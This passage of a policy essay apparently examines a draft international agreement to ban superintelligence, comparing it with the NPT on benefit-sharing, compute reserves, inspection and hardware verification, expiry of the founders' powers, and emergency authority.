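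AI chips might provide one. Scher and colleagues mention that manufacturers could build new chips that work only with continued approval from several parties. They intend this for states that withdraw, but if a wider body were one of those parties, it could disable the chips of a custodian that overstayed its mandate. The technology is not ready, and neither Washington nor Beijing would readily let others shut down its data centres.

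### What a fair exchange would contain

Article IV of the NPT promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. The draft agreement offers access to chips, along with a suggestion that countries might pool resources, but it would not entitle any state to a particular amount. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* gives more weight to sharing benefits, treating both the distribution of AI's benefits and the control of its risks as tasks for the whole world.

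The promise would be stronger if the founders could not easily withdraw it. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. The AI equivalent would be a few internationally run data centres that hold approved models and give every party a fixed share of computing time. An order like the one that shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models in June 2026 would then do less damage. Each extra copy of a model could be stolen, so the reserve should probably hold only models that governments are willing to see spread.

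Article VI of the NPT requires negotiations on disarmament. Under a ban on superintelligence, the founders would have no superintelligence to dismantle, but they would keep the strongest existing models, and the limits on training would stop other countries from catching up. Scher and colleagues say that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead", but an outsider might say that it preserves that lead. A counterpart to Article VI would therefore put the founders' models under inspection and set dates for retiring the dangerous ones or sharing defences against them.

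The custodians would also have to admit inspectors from other countries. The draft would largely meet this requirement if inspectors from third states joined every team and a Council member could not vote on an inspection of its own territory. The UN Charter already has a similar rule for parties to some disputes, and Baruch wanted a stronger one in 1946.

The founders would object that foreign inspectors might learn their secrets. The draft allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites but acknowledges that other states may find this unfair. Scher and Thiergart describe a better answer, a sealed processor beside each chip that could confirm whether the chip was doing its declared work without revealing that work. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. If it works, Kenya could check an American data centre without seeing its code.

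An expiry rule determines what happens to an arrangement when nobody can agree on its future. In 1990 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date, so any permanent member could prolong them by vetoing a resolution to lift them. They lasted until 2003. The European force in Bosnia has needed a new Security Council mandate every year since 2004, so a veto would end that arrangement.

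The founders' special powers could lapse while the ban on superintelligence continued, since it would be reckless to let the ban lapse because a conference had failed. For example, the Council's authority might end every three years unless two-thirds of the other parties voted to renew it. If they did not, that authority would pass to an assembly of all parties. The non-nuclear states had no such option in 1995, when they could only let the treaty itself expire.

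The United States and China may well not accept any of this, since the five nuclear-weapon states have accepted so little of it. If they did, others might be more willing to help them. The two countries would need the Dutch to control exports of chip-making machines, other governments to report smuggled chips, and engineers everywhere to come forward when they see something wrong.

### Would an emergency make consent unnecessary?

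Someone who thinks superintelligence may be only months away could consider all these arrangements irrelevant, and argue that an effective ban imposed without consent is much better than a fair process that ends in extinction. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. If that is even roughly right, two governments that could stop the danger today should do so without waiting for a conference.

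This is a good argument for stopping, but not for an exclusive right to build. It also presents effectiveness and consent as alternatives, when effective control of AI depends partly on consent. Scher and colleagues think it is probably easy to find a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. A government that resents the rules can hide a small cluster or decline to look for one. As the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, small clusters will matter more, and the two custodians will depend more on governments they did not consult.

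Someone other than the holder of the emergency powers should also have to declare when the emergency is over. In the Roman Republic, a consul named a dictator in a crisis, normally on the Senate's advice, for no more than six months. The office did little harm for centuries, until Sulla took it without a time limit and Julius Caesar later took it for life.

Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body may change a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The same rule could apply to the Council itself. The United States and China would act at once, but their powers over other states would lapse after, say, a year unless a wider body approved them. If that body refused, the two governments could still stop their own laboratories without anyone's permission.
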